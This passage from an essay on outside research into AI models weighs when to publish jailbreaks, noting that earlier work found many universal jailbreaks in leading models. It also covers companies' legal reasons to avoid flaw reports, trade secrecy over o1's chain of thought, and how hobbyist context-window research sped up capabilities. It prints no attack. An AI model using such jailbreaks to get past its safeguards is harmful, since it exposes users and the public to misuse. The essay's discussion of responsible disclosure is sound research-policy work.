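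Misuse is the most serious concern. Earlier research involving one of the August 2026 review's two authors combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Keeping any one jailbreak secret therefore offers limited protection, but publishing one before it is fixed still saves an attacker time. Delaying publication for a few months, as is common for security flaws in ordinary software, seems a better compromise than never publishing.

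Companies also have a legal reason to avoid receiving reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a record of a developer knowing about a flaw could later help someone prove negligence. This may explain some of the silence, but there is no direct evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's.

Protecting trade secrets can conflict with outside research. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's raw chain of thought. Researchers would need that text to check whether the written steps are faithful. Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to restrict research just because it may be against their interests, but a company is unlikely to apply that promise to everything it keeps private. Anthropic's publication of the constitution suggests that some internal documents do little harm to share, though a description of Claude's values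 is less useful to a competitor than the model's weights or training data.

Another concern is that outsiders' discoveries speed up gains in AI capability. The hobbyists' work on context windows did this, since DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba all used YaRN. bloc97 and kaiokendev needed released weights for their experiments, so anyone who wants AI progress to slow down has a reason to oppose releasing more. That reason applies much less to legal protection and reporting channels, which mostly help people find faults in models that companies have already released.
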